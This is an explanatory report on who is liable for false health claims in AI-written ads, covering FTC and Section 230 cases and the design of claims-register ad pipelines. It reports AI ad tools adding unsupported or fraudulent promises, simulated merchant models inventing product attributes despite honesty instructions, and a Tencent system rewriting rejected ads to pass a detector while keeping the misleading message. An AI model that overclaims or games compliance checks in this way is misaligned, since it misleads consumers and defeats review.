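Harry Chang made his Rosabella video with software from Google, HeyGen and ElevenLabs and published it on TikTok. Companies like these can be liable for a false health claim, but usually only if they knew about the deception or helped write the claim. Nobody appears to have won a judgment against such a company over a health claim its AI wrote, so the best guides are cases about fake reviews, diet pills and stock scams.

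### The Rytr case

Rytr sells an online writing service that uses generative AI, according to the FTC's *Complaint* against the company. In 2024 it offered 43 "use cases", including emails, ads and product descriptions, and subscribers could generate unlimited text for $29 a month. One use case, "Testimonial & Review", drafted customer reviews. A subscriber entered a product name or some keywords and chose a tone, and the software returned up to three drafts.

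In September 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with violating the FTC Act. It alleged that the reviews Rytr drafted for subscribers contained specific details unrelated to anything the subscriber had entered, so they would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. It counted 24 subscribers who had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. The main charge used a theory called means and instrumentalities, under which supplying others with the tools to deceive is itself a violation. The FTC also called the review feature an unfair practice, meaning one likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

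Two consumer groups supported the case. Truth in Advertising (2024) emphasized that subscribers could get a review without entering anything about their own experience of the product. Consumer Reports (2024) thought people would likely use the service to mass-produce fraudulent reviews.

Rytr, which had already dropped the feature, agreed to settle. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred the company from selling any service dedicated to writing consumer reviews or promoted for that purpose. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. The Commission approved the order 3–2 in December 2024.

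The two dissenting commissioners were Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson pointed out that the FTC hadn't identified any published review written with Rytr. He agreed that the law forbids selling a tool with no real use except deception, but noted that customers could use Rytr to draft honest reviews. On the majority's theory, he argued, the makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable because someone might use their products to write a false ad. He also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling that Sony could lawfully sell its Betamax video recorder because it had substantial legal uses, even though some owners might use it to infringe copyright.

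Holyoak (2024) stressed in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that customers could edit the draft reviews. She suggested that a draft review of a dog shampoo might mention shedding and remind the owner that the dog had been shedding more since using it.

Nobody has personal experience of 10,000 products, so it is hard to believe that a user who generated that many reviews was drawing on experience, though an occasional user may have been. But the number doesn't show that anyone posted the reviews or that Rytr knew about it, and the FTC alleged neither. The agency could have answered most of the dissenters' objections with examples of published fake reviews and evidence that Rytr had ignored a warning.

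Ferguson became chairman of the FTC in 2025. That July, the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to review past orders and, where appropriate, set aside those that unduly burdened AI innovation. On December 22, 2025, Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two commissioners, voted to set aside the Rytr order, with the company's consent. They concluded in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the facts in the complaint had never amounted to a violation. The FTC added that it would continue to pursue those who use AI to break the law.

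### What remains of means and instrumentalities

Rytr settled in 2024 and consented to the 2025 order, so no court ruled on either one. The theory is about a century old. In a 1922 case, the Supreme Court held a clothing company responsible for labels that falsely described its clothes as wool, even though the shops that bought the clothes knew the truth. Ferguson and Meador didn't reject the theory and listed three situations in which it can apply.

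A supplier can be liable for giving sellers deceptive marketing material that they pass on to consumers, as the organizers of pyramid schemes often do. A writing tool that returns "clinically proven energy" to a vitamin seller seems to do much the same. But Ferguson and Meador saw no allegation that Rytr had created deceptive material, even though the FTC had alleged that the tool would write a detailed review from just a product name. They apparently regard the customer as the author even if the software supplies the details. As long as they hold that view, the FTC is unlikely to sue a tool maker on this ground.

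A product can also be illegal because it is inherently deceptive. For decades the FTC pursued the makers of punchboards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries. A program sold only for making fake clinical-trial certificates would probably qualify, but ad-writing software would not, because it has many honest uses.

Otherwise, the supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive. In one older case, a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark to a company that misled buyers about who had made the clocks. The clockmaker was liable because it knew this and did nothing. An AI tool maker would be in a similar position if a seller told the tool maker's support staff that it had no studies and wanted copy promising a cure.

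A tool maker's knowledge will often be harder to prove for health claims than for fake reviews. Ten thousand reviews from one account are immediately suspicious, but a "clinically proven" claim may be true, and the tool maker doesn't have the seller's trial to check it against. It may know its software's general error rate, for example from tests showing that the software adds an unsupported benefit to one vitamin ad in fifty. Ferguson and Meador refer to what the supplier knows about "the person" who receives the product, which suggests that a general error rate wouldn't be enough for them.

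### LeadClick and the fake news sites

Courts have accepted more general knowledge as enough for liability when a company was more closely involved in the deception. In the leading advertising case, the Second Circuit's *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC* (2016), LeadClick managed a network of affiliates that advertised weight-loss products for LeanSpa, a supplement seller. LeanSpa typically paid LeadClick $35 to $45 for each customer who signed up for a free trial, and LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of that to the affiliate responsible.

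Some affiliates ran fake news sites, where a supposed reporter claimed to have tested the product and made-up readers praised it. The FTC's investigator was able to identify 24 affiliate sites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa, and all 24 were fake news sites.

LeadClick argued that it hadn't created the sites. The court held that a company is liable if it knows about a deception and either takes part in it directly or has the authority to control it. LeadClick met both conditions. Its staff recruited affiliates who used fake news sites, and its standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval. One employee advised an affiliate that a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks was "much more realistic" than a larger claim. Another told an affiliate to keep the fake reporter's picture and add the word "advertorial". The company had to pay $11.9 million,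 according to the FTC.

The court relied partly on *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a case from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Neovi created checks for its customers and delivered them without proper verification. It was liable because it had reason to believe that a vast number of the checks drew on accounts without authorization. The FTC didn't have to show that Neovi knew about each unauthorized check.

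Ad software now does some of the work that LeadClick's staff did, such as rewriting a headline because another version attracts more clicks. If no employee reads the result, the FTC may struggle to prove that the company knew about a particular claim. The FTC could cite *Neovi* to argue that a company aware of many false claims in its system can be liable without knowing about each one. A platform that writes and delivers ads resembles Neovi more than a company like Rytr does, since Rytr only gives its customer a draft.

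LeadClick also claimed protection under Section 230, the US law that often shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2016), the court rejected this defense because LeadClick had materially contributed to what made the sites unlawful, and because the FTC was suing over LeadClick's own deception.

### How Section 230 works

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a libelous message that a user had posted. Because Prodigy removed some offensive messages, the court considered it a publisher, responsible for everything it left up. A service that removed nothing was therefore safer from lawsuits. Congress passed Section 230 the following year to end this incentive not to remove messages.

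Judge Nelson (2024), in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, explains how the Ninth Circuit applies the law. A company has protection if it can show three things:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The plaintiff's claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the content.
3. Someone else provided the content.

AI-written ads raise doubts mainly about the last condition. Under the statute, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it, so an advertiser and a platform can both be providers of the same ad. The Ninth Circuit takes this to mean that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal.

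Its main example is a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a service that matched people with spare rooms. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, by choosing from a limited set of answers. Those questions were the alleged housing discrimination, so the site lost its protection. A dating site that asks about race or religion would keep its protection in a libel suit over a user's false profile, because the questions don't make the profile libelous.

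In *Calise*, one plaintiff had paid for a car engine kit that never arrived, and another had bought a toy that looked completely different from the one in the ad. They alleged that Meta sought advertisers in China even though it knew that nearly 30% of their ads broke its policies. The court decided that Meta's help to advertisers was neutral, since honest advertisers got it too. Section 230 therefore barred the claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. The contract claims survived because Meta's duty to keep its promises doesn't depend on its being a publisher.

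### When the platform's AI writes the ad

The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest sued Meta over Facebook ads that showed him endorsing cryptocurrency scams. Midpage's *Andrew Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) summarizes his claim that Meta's AI features helped create the ads, a kind of argument the *Calise* plaintiffs didn't make. A California federal judge declined to dismiss Forrest's case under Section 230 because the two sides disagreed about the facts of Meta's role.

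In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same district, reached a similar result in *Bouck v. Meta*. The plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after clicking ads that impersonated the market analyst Savita Subramanian. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's tools to make at least 86 versions of these ads. One of the tools, Advantage+ Creative, writes ad text with generative AI.

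The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling, including Seeborg's account of a test by a Reuters journalist. The journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. Some of the ads repeated this offer, and others added new promises, including steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg attributed the new wording to Meta, although the tool wouldn't have produced it without the user's idea. He concluded that Section 230 wouldn't protect Meta if the plaintiffs could prove that the scam ads were made this way. The claims of negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding fraud went forward, according to *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), on Tushnet's blog.

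On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Northern District of California, 2026), a suit over the same kind of scam. Those plaintiffs blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the ads rather than its software for writing them.

The law professor Eric Goldman suggests in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't cover any new text that a model writes. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, argue that AI ad tools are neutral because they work the same way for every advertiser and their output depends on what the advertiser enters.

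That argument is stronger for some ads than for others, as three invented examples for a multivitamin show:

| What the seller enters | What the platform's AI writes | Source of the unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| "Cures fatigue" | "Cure your fatigue today" | The seller |
| "May help with tiredness" | "Relieves tiredness" | Both, since the AI made it stronger |
| "Multivitamin, 60 tablets" | "Clinically proven energy" | The AI |

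If the seller enters the claim that a product cures a disease, the platform can reasonably argue that its software only changed the wording, but if the seller enters only a product name, the software has supplied everything that makes the ad illegal. The Katten lawyers' argument is weakest in the second situation, because nothing in the seller's input called for a claim of clinical proof. The Reuters test is closer to the first, since the journalist supplied the fraudulent promise, so an ad generated from only a product name would make an even clearer case than *Bouck*. No court appears to have ruled on such an ad.

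Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June 2026, before anyone had proved the facts. He reasoned that if Meta's own false statements had led people to buy the stock, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal law bars class actions of that type under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July. Buyers of a vitamin wouldn't face this obstacle, because the federal law covers only securities.

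### What a plaintiff still has to prove

A platform that loses Section 230 protection isn't automatically liable. To prove that Meta aided a fraud, for example, the *Bouck* plaintiffs needed to show that it knew about the fraud. Meta responded that its ad review relied heavily on automated systems. Seeborg was not persuaded, because Meta had chosen to use software and he thought even a cursory look at the ads would have raised suspicion. Goldman thinks Seeborg skipped the difficult question of when a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

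A reviewer should quickly suspect an ad in which a famous analyst offers free stock tips in a WhatsApp group, or one for a supplement that "cures diabetes." The claim "clinically proven to improve joint flexibility" shouldn't raise suspicion as quickly, because the seller may have a trial that supports it.

The FTC could compare a platform that writes the benefit claim to an ad agency, which can be liable for a claim it should have known was deceptive. A platform whose software received "60 tablets" and returned "clinically proven" would struggle to show it had no reason to doubt the claim. This is only an analogy, and the Commission, which has just withdrawn the Rytr order, would have to accept it.

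Section 230 may also change. In April 2026, in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, the Ninth Circuit held that the law barred claims that Facebook's design had encouraged anti-Rohingya content and violence in Myanmar. Two of the three judges, Berzon and Nelson, wrote separately to criticize their court's precedents, as the Daily Journal's *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks* describes. Nelson would return to the older rule for distributors such as bookstores, which are liable for unlawful content only if they knew or had reason to know about it.

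In August 2026 the same court ruled in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Judge Nguyen, 2026) that Meta couldn't immediately appeal a trial judge's rejection of its Section 230 defense. A platform that loses on Section 230 early in a case therefore usually has to keep litigating or settle.

### Do usage policies shift the responsibility?

Model providers and writing-tool companies typically forbid deceptive uses in their terms, and that would include citing an invented clinical trial. The terms also tend to make the customer responsible for checking the text before publishing it.

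Terms like these are a contract between the company and its customer. A shopper who buys a useless supplement hasn't agreed to them, and they don't bind the FTC, so they don't settle what the company owes the public. They may matter later, if a tool maker that has had to pay because of a seller's false claim tries to recover the money from the seller.

Enforcing a usage policy that bans unsupported health claims is evidence of good faith. But the right to reject copy or suspend a customer under that policy is also a form of control, and the *LeadClick* court relied on LeadClick's power to approve its affiliates' pages. A tool maker that knows about a deceptive customer and never uses its power to stop them could face the same argument.

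A company's promises can also create duties. After *Calise* returned to the trial court, the judge ruled in April 2025 that Meta had bound itself to "take appropriate action" against scam ads, according to Courthouse News. Goldman criticized the ruling in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, writing that Section 230 "may never recover". In *Bouck*, by contrast, Seeborg read the terms before him as imposing duties on users but only stating aspirations for Meta.

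Platforms also rely on their terms as a defense. The Consumer Federation of America has sued Meta over scam ads. Winters, who works for the group, reports that Meta wants the case dismissed because everyone with a Facebook account agreed to its terms of service.

### Who can prevent the harm at least cost?

Economists who study liability often recommend placing it on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For most health claims, that is the advertiser. The seller of a joint supplement knows whether it has a 12-week trial, so it can check a headline against its evidence in minutes. Nobody else can do this without asking the seller for its files.

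Holding only advertisers responsible has a weakness, though, because many can't pay or can't be found. TruHeight and its owners, for example, couldn't pay most of the judgment against them. In the penny-stock cases, the scammers operated through WhatsApp groups, and their victims sued Meta instead.

A tool maker doesn't have the evidence for a health claim and may never see the published ad, but it can change the software for all its customers at once, for example by having it leave the benefit blank when the product record doesn't list one. Nelson would make platforms liable once they have notice of a problem. Applying the same rule to tool makers would spare them from investigating every customer. But some notices will be wrong. A competitor could report every claim a rival makes, including the true ones, and a company that can't judge the evidence would be tempted to block them all. Notice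 would work better for problems in the software's own output, such as repeatedly inventing trials, because the tool maker can confirm these from its records.

A platform that writes the ad copy is better placed than an ordinary tool maker to catch unsupported claims, because it sees what the seller entered, what its software added and what it is about to publish. It also earns money from the ad. It can check whether the seller has mentioned a trial, though not whether the trial is sound. The cheapest arrangement would probably make the platform responsible for any claimed benefits its software adds and the seller responsible for the whole ad.

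Ferguson's warning about stifling new technology also applies here. Platforms facing broad liability might stop offering writing tools to health advertisers, and small sellers with honest claims would lose the most. A duty limited to claims the software adds would reduce that risk, because a platform could meet it by having the software write only about benefits the seller entered.

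## Can a generator be limited to claims that already have evidence?

Software that writes only about benefits the seller entered can still produce unsupported ads, because the seller can enter anything. A stricter design lets the software use only claims that someone has already matched with evidence. Companies can mostly do this for text with existing tools. The design works less well for pictures and for the impression that several approved lines create together, and it has no effect on ads that people write without the software.

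The design depends on a claims register, the company's list of approved claims, each with its evidence and conditions of use. A generation pipeline, the sequence of software steps that turns product data into published ad copy, would use the register like this:

1. Look up the entries for the exact product.
2. Give the language model those entries and no other information about benefits.
3. Check each finished ad against the entries.
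4. Send any claim that isn't in the register to a person, who approves it with evidence or rejects it.
5. Save the published text, with the entry behind each claim.

### An entry for a joint supplement

A register entry for the FTC staff's joint supplement, tested for 12 weeks in people over 65, might look like this, with an invented dose and review date:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved wording | "Adults over 65 gained more joint flexibility than a placebo group in a 12-week trial" |
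| Evidence | Trial report, European studies, outside expert's review |
| Product and dose | Formula 3, 1,500 milligrams a day |
| Population | Adults over 65 |
| Required disclosure | Age group and 12-week period, next to the claim |
| Not supported | Pain relief, arthritis treatment, results within days, benefits for younger people |
| Review date | One year after approval, or sooner if the formula changes or a new trial appears |

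The dose field helps prevent a mismatch like the one in NBTY's DHA supplement. The "not supported" field is included because a language model can't tell from the approved wording that the trial didn't measure pain.

Procter and Gamble already has a register of this kind. According to *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI*, the company's Claim Advisor tool searches a "Claim Log" of legally approved claims and images, and each claim has an ID that leads to its technical documents. Staff can reuse a logged claim, for example on a similar product variant or in another sales channel, which saves time because the company says a new claim can take weeks or months. But a "similar" variant may contain less of the active ingredient, so a company should require staff to compare the formulas before reusing a health claim.

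Claim Advisor finds claims by semantic similarity. It converts the query and each stored claim into lists of numbers and returns the claims whose numbers are closest to the query's. This suits an employee who is browsing for ideas and will read the results. It is riskier in an automatic pipeline, because claims about joint flexibility and joint pain are close in meaning but need different evidence. Such a pipeline should look up claims by product code and formula number instead. Amazon's MarketingFM improved for a similar reason when it stopped retrieving products by similarity.

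### Writing from the entry

Suppose the model receives only the joint supplement's entry. It could write:

> In a 12-week trial, people over 65 became more flexible than those given a placebo.

This is a permitted paraphrase. The words differ from the approved wording, but the benefit, the comparison, the age group and the period are the same. The model could also write:

> Move freely again, without the ache.

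This line claims more than the trial showed. The trial didn't measure aches, the word "again" implies that buyers will move as they used to, and the line omits the age group and period. A rule that forbids disease names or "clinically proven" wouldn't catch it.

A company can limit a model to its source material by instructing it, by training it or by fixing the text of the claim. *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with the Chinese online retailer JD.com that uses the first two methods. Each seller supplies a list of selling points, and the prompt tells the model to use only words from that list. The team also removed training examples whose human-written ads included details that couldn't be inferred from the list, so that the model wouldn't learn to add its own.

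To test the system, human reviewers read ads for 500 products and rejected any text that included a selling point not on the seller's list, exaggerated a claim or was clumsily written. They passed 98.2% of the texts and rejected about nine. One rejected ad, for a study device, included "Blue Light Protection" when the seller had listed only a "Smart Eye Care Mode". Another used "Permanently Resists Discoloration" for a sealant when the seller had listed "Resists Discoloration".

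Special training may not have been necessary. Alibaba's general-purpose model Qwen3, which worked from similar prompts, passed 99.6% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 passed 97.8%. By contrast, merchant models in Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace invented attributes in most listings despite instructions to be honest. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that "use only this list" is easier to follow than "be honest". The JD.com models also weren't competing for buyers.

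The reviewers compared each ad with the seller's list of selling points, but nobody checked whether the list was accurate. One list, for rice crackers for babies from six months, included a "teeth grinding function". Reviewers rejected the ad because it copied the list word for word, not because of that claim. A health advertiser would need evidence for the function before listing it, and would often prefer ads that copied the list's wording.

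Limiting a model to permitted words also doesn't stop it from leaving words out. Australia's official list of permitted claims includes "Helps reduce occurrence of symptoms of eczema/dermatitis". A model could shorten this to "Reduce eczema", a much stronger claim that uses only permitted words.

The safest method is for the software to insert an approved claim word for word and let the model write only the text around it, such as an opening line or a call to action. This may reduce clicks. When Liu and colleagues replaced Amazon's fixed ad templates with text written for each keyword, clicks rose by 8% on mobile and 9% on desktop. But those templates were entirely generic, like "Come Find Your Favorite" followed by the keyword, so fixing a single sentence would probably reduce clicks by less.

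Search headlines need extra care because they are limited to 30 characters. "Joint Flexibility After 65" fits, at 26 characters, and keeps the age group. It leaves out the 12 weeks, so the software must show it only with a description that includes them.

### Checking and signing off

*A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content* (2026) describes a sensible design for the check. The software selects the requirements that apply to a piece of content, then gives a pass or fail on each one, with a reason for every failure. For the joint supplement, the requirements would include the age group, the period and the absence of any pain claim. A reviewer can act faster on "fails: mentions aches, which the trial did not measure" than on a score.

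Amazon's MarketingFM is a large working example of automated checking. Fixed rules reject ads containing words such as "sale" and "discounts". Then a language model compares each ad with the keyword and the product descriptions and scores it from 0 to 5 on relevance and on how well it suits a general audience. Because the model's information comes from product listings, it can catch an ad that departs from the listing but not an error in the listing itself.

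Liu and colleagues compared these automated decisions with human ones on 150,000 ads. The two matched 89.57% of the time, but human reviewers had accepted 97.21% of the ads, so accepting every ad would have matched their decisions more often. The automated check passed more than half of the ads that people had rejected. It also rejected ads that people had accepted, and these made up 8.9% of all the ads.

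If Amazon had sent human reviewers only the ads that failed the automated check, they would have read about 15,000 ads instead of 150,000, but about 2,300 ads that people had rejected would still have gone out. Liu and colleagues put the cost of the check at 1/200 of human review. They don't report how well it caught overclaiming in particular, and a check built for health claims could do better or worse.

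Ordinary marketing standards can also exclude details that the evidence requires. Amazon's reviewers reject copy that is "too specific" or that narrows the audience by age or sex, and these two reasons account for 28% of all rejections. For example, they fault "birthday gifts for kids" when the search was for "birthday gifts". By the same standard, a joint supplement ad that mentions people over 65 could fail when a shopper has searched only for "joint supplement". A company that adapts such a system for health products should exempt the conditions in the register, or the check will remove them.

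Claims that aren't in the register need human approval, and Claim Advisor shows how a company can generate many of them. Procter and Gamble tests claims with MaxDiff, a method in which consumers see a few claims at a time and pick the best and the worst. The company built 300 examples from past studies to put in the prompt of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One type of example listed the claims that had ranked second to sixth, followed by the winner. The model then followed this pattern to write new claims.

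The company tested 30 claims in each of three rounds:

| Round | Who wrote the claims | Highly appealing | Appealing | Less appealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human experts | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| 2 | Claim Advisor | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| 3 | Claim Advisor | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks. The company scored each claim by how often consumers picked it as the best when it appeared. The paper seems to describe each round as comparing only its own 30 claims. If so, the average score would be the same in every round, however good the claims were. With five claims on screen, for example, it would be 20%. All 30 claims could then clear the cutoff only if none was much less popular than the others. That could happen with 30 excellent claims or 30 similar ones, and the paper reports that heavily instructed models tended to repeat themselves.

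The test also measured only appeal. New claims still had to pass technical tests and legal review, and the paper doesn't report how many did. This order is risky for health products because, by the time a scientist sees the claims, consumers have already picked the most attractive ones and the marketing team has a reason to want them approved. It would be safer to write the register entries first and use consumer tests only to choose between permitted paraphrases.

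Drug companies have long had medical, legal and regulatory reviewers check promotional pieces for prescription drugs before release, a process often called MLR review. The marketing team attaches a reference to each factual claim, and the reviewers compare the claims with those references and with the drug's FDA-approved labeling. That labeling gives drug companies a starting register of supported claims, which supplement companies lack.

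This review is slow and depends on specialists, so it is an obvious place to use AI. *RegGuard* (2026) describes an AI assistant that retrieves regulations and guidance to answer drug companies' questions, and cites a survey in which 56% of companies had trouble hiring regulatory staff. But answering questions about rules is a different task from reviewing an ad, so the paper's results don't show whether AI makes promotional review faster or more accurate. A useful trial would count the unsupported claims that get published as well as the days saved, because a tool can shorten review by making reviewers less careful.

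### Keeping the log

The last step is to save the complete ad as it appeared, including the image and the combination of headline and description, along with the date, the model, the prompt, the register entry and the person who approved it. For ads that software writes after the viewer arrives, this may be the only copy.

The company can also use the log to find every ad that relies on a given entry. If a new trial finds that the joint supplement has no effect, the company can search for the entry's number and withdraw those ads. Without the log, someone would have to search thousands of paraphrases for anything that sounds like a flexibility claim.

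### Why a platform's approval isn't evidence

Some companies build the limit into the model by rewarding it during training for text that passes the platform's ad filter. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese search company Baidu. Training rewards the model for predicted conversions (sales and similar user actions) and for varied, accurate text, and penalizes individual words on a blacklist. The share of ads that passed Baidu's risk-control software rose from 82.70% with the previous model to 93.98% with the new one.

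The experiments also show a trade-off between conversions and semantic quality, a score that combines correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims. Adding a reward for conversions to a basic version lowered the semantic quality score from 0.881 to 0.658. Adding a reward for semantic quality to a later version raised the score from 0.621 to 0.935 but cut predicted conversions from 0.32% to 0.18%. A company that tracks only its sales would therefore be tempted to weaken the limit on claims.

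Baidu's software screens for exaggerated or risky wording, so an ad can pass without anyone having seen a trial that supports it. *R^3* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between passing a screen and having evidence more clearly. It describes a system built at the Chinese technology company Tencent that rewrites rejected video ads until they pass. The system edits the script, generates new speech in a clone of the original speaker's voice and replaces the subtitles. The rewritten text passed Tencent's detector 85.5% of the time.

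The success rate depended on the type of violation. Rewrites of superlatives such as "No.1" passed 98.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for misleading exaggeration, such as a promise that a cream makes people look 20 years younger. A superlative can be fixed by changing the wording, but judging whether a statement exaggerates requires knowing what the product does, and the system has no information about that beyond the ad itself.

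The system's instructions require it to keep the advertiser's commercial intent. If an ad says a powder "cures joint pain" and the rewrite says it "helps you enjoy every step", the rewrite may pass the detector while viewers still expect pain relief. A pipeline with a register would start from the evidence and drop the pain claim. The cloned voice is also a problem if the speaker is a real customer giving a testimonial, because the edited video contains words the customer never said.

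### Official lists as ready-made registers

In some countries the government publishes a list of claims, which could save companies much of the work of building a register. The European Union's list is the strictest. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/1118* (2026), which refuses a company's application for a new claim, restates the rule that health claims on foods are prohibited unless authorised. Food supplements count as foods. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the science, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise the claim and on what conditions.

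For example, the EU allows companies to claim that vitamin B12 "contributes to the reduction of tiredness and fatigue" if the product contains a set minimum of the vitamin. Companies can reword the claim if it still means the same thing to consumers. "Vitamin B12 helps reduce tiredness" would probably qualify, but "all-day energy" probably would not. A vague reference to good health must have a specific authorised claim beside it, so the multivitamin sold "for energy and health" would need at least one.

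Software can easily check much of this by looking up the nutrient, confirming the amount and comparing the sentence with the authorised one. The advertiser doesn't need its own trial, because EFSA has already assessed the evidence for the nutrient. But an authorised claim can leave a misleading impression by US standards. The EU's wording doesn't mention deficiency, which FTC staff would expect a multivitamin ad to explain.

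The EU system also keeps out claims that may be true. A lawyer quoted in DairyReporter's *How functional food claims are regulated* (2025) counted 47 fibre claims submitted to EFSA, of which the EU authorised six. The Commission has paused more than 2,000 assessments of claims about plant ingredients. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2025) that companies can't use these claims while they wait, unless transitional rules allow it. By mid-July 2026, only one ingredient had received a positive opinion from EFSA that year, according to NutraIngredients' *mid year regulatory round up updates from europe* (2026).

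The US and EU can treat probiotic claims very differently. Bayer won its US case over digestive claims for a probiotic. According to DairyReporter, the European Ombudsman has backed the view that even the word "probiotic" is a health claim, and that the evidence is too weak to authorise it.

Australia's list controls the wording of claims for "listed medicines", a category that includes most supplements, but sellers are responsible for the evidence. An official at the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the Australian regulator, put the number of permitted claims, called indications, at 778, according to NutraIngredients' *TGA to work on updating guidance for listed medicines permitted indications* (2025). The TGA doesn't evaluate evidence when it adds an indication to the list or before a listed medicine goes on sale. The seller certifies compliance with the rules and must hold the evidence.

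The list, the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Therapeutic Goods (Permissible Indications) Determination (No. 1) 2025* (2025), is structured much like a company's register. Each entry gives the indication, the type of evidence the seller needs and any special requirements. A seller can claim that a product will "enhance/promote energy levels" with either scientific evidence or evidence of traditional use, but the product's presentation must not refer to chronic fatigue syndrome. A claim about temporary weight loss requires scientific evidence and three label statements, one of which warns that the loss may not last longer than three months.

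Sellers can reword an indication on the label if they don't change its meaning or intent. The new wording must not suggest that the product treats a serious condition, or prevents or cures any condition. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) explains that sellers can also add official qualifiers, such as "in adults" or "after exercise", to match the indication to their evidence. A seller that relies on traditional use must say so on the label.

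A generator that follows this list would avoid promising cures but could still advertise a product that doesn't work. The software can confirm that "enhance energy levels" is a permitted phrase, but, as in the United States, someone has to read the seller's evidence to know whether it supports the claim.

Official lists also contain mistakes, and a generator would copy them. The 2025 version of the Australian list corrected an entry that said "reducing" urinary pH instead of "increasing". The TGA's *Changes to the Permissible Indications Determination* (2026), a consultation paper from June, notes that the eczema entry lacks the word "mild", although listed medicines may refer only to mild forms of the condition. The entry appears in the official records of 67 medicines. The paper also reports that 379 medicines with claims about the thyroid don't have to carry a warning for people with thyroid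 conditions, although similar claims about pregnancy require a warning.

| | European Union (foods and supplements) | Australia (listed medicines) | United States (supplement advertising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence before the claim appears? | EFSA and the Commission | The seller | The seller |
| What must a checker compare? | The ad, the authorised wording and the nutrient's amount | The ad, the permitted wording and the seller's evidence | What consumers understand and the seller's evidence |
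| Which true claims can't a seller make? | Any that the EU hasn't authorised, apart from transitional cases | Any outside the list | Few, although FDA rules limit disease claims |

In the United States, the joint supplement's seller can advertise the result as soon as it has adequate evidence, but must judge for itself what is adequate. In the EU, it would have to apply for authorisation and wait, even with an excellent trial. A company that sells in both places could keep one register with a field for each country, so that the software doesn't use the unauthorised claim in ads for a European audience.

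### Where the design fails

A register of sentences doesn't control the pictures in an ad. An ad could quote the joint trial accurately above a generated image of a white-haired woman sprinting upstairs, and many viewers would expect far more than a modest gain in flexibility. The reviewers who tested JD.com's system rejected images with distorted hands, floating products or products of the wrong size, but their criteria didn't cover what an image implies about the product's effects. The system can also choose backgrounds based on each user's past clicks, which produces pictures that no reviewer has seen.

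Procter and Gamble keeps approved images in the same log as approved claims. This works if the software picks from the stored images instead of generating new ones. Researchers are also working on checks for generated images. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) compares images with written rules. Of the roughly 2,950 items in its advertising data, 333 concern medicines and health products, food and nutrition claims, or slimming.

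Approved claims can also combine into an unapproved one. Australia's list permits "relieve mild fever" and, separately, "aids recovery from illness". An ad that combines them as "Relieves mild fever and aids recovery from illness" makes the product sound like a flu treatment. Australian rules prohibit combined indications that change the meaning of either part or imply a cure. They also prohibit combining pregnancy indications with any others in the same sentence.

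Reviewing every combination in advance is rarely practical. A company with 40 approved lines has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible sets of three. It could instead approve a small number of complete ads, or let the software combine lines only within groups that a reviewer has read together. Either way, the automated check should cover the assembled ad, since each line will pass on its own.

The evidence for a claim can go out of date while its register entry stays the same. POM Wonderful went on advertising its first heart study after two larger trials had failed to confirm it. A register that stored only the first study would have kept supplying the claim. A review date helps, but it can come months after a bad result, so the entry should also name someone outside sales who must reopen it when a new trial appears or the manufacturer changes the formula.

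The hardest problem is people who don't want their claims limited. TruHeight's contractor, according to the FTC, and Harry Chang both used ordinary consumer AI tools, so a pipeline limited to supported claims at either supplement company wouldn't have stopped them. Affiliates can use the same tools.

A company can find ads made outside its pipeline by comparing the ads that are running with its log. An employee could search Meta's Ad Library for the brand name each week and look for ads with no matching entry. These would come from an affiliate, an impostor or a colleague who had bypassed the system. The company could also give affiliates a financial reason to use the pipeline by refusing to pay commission on sales from any other copy.

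None of this stops an owner who wants to make a false claim. The owner can add "clinically proven" to the register, attach an irrelevant study and approve the entry. The software will then repeat the claim in every ad, and the log will show who approved it.

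## Can software judge whether a claim is supported?

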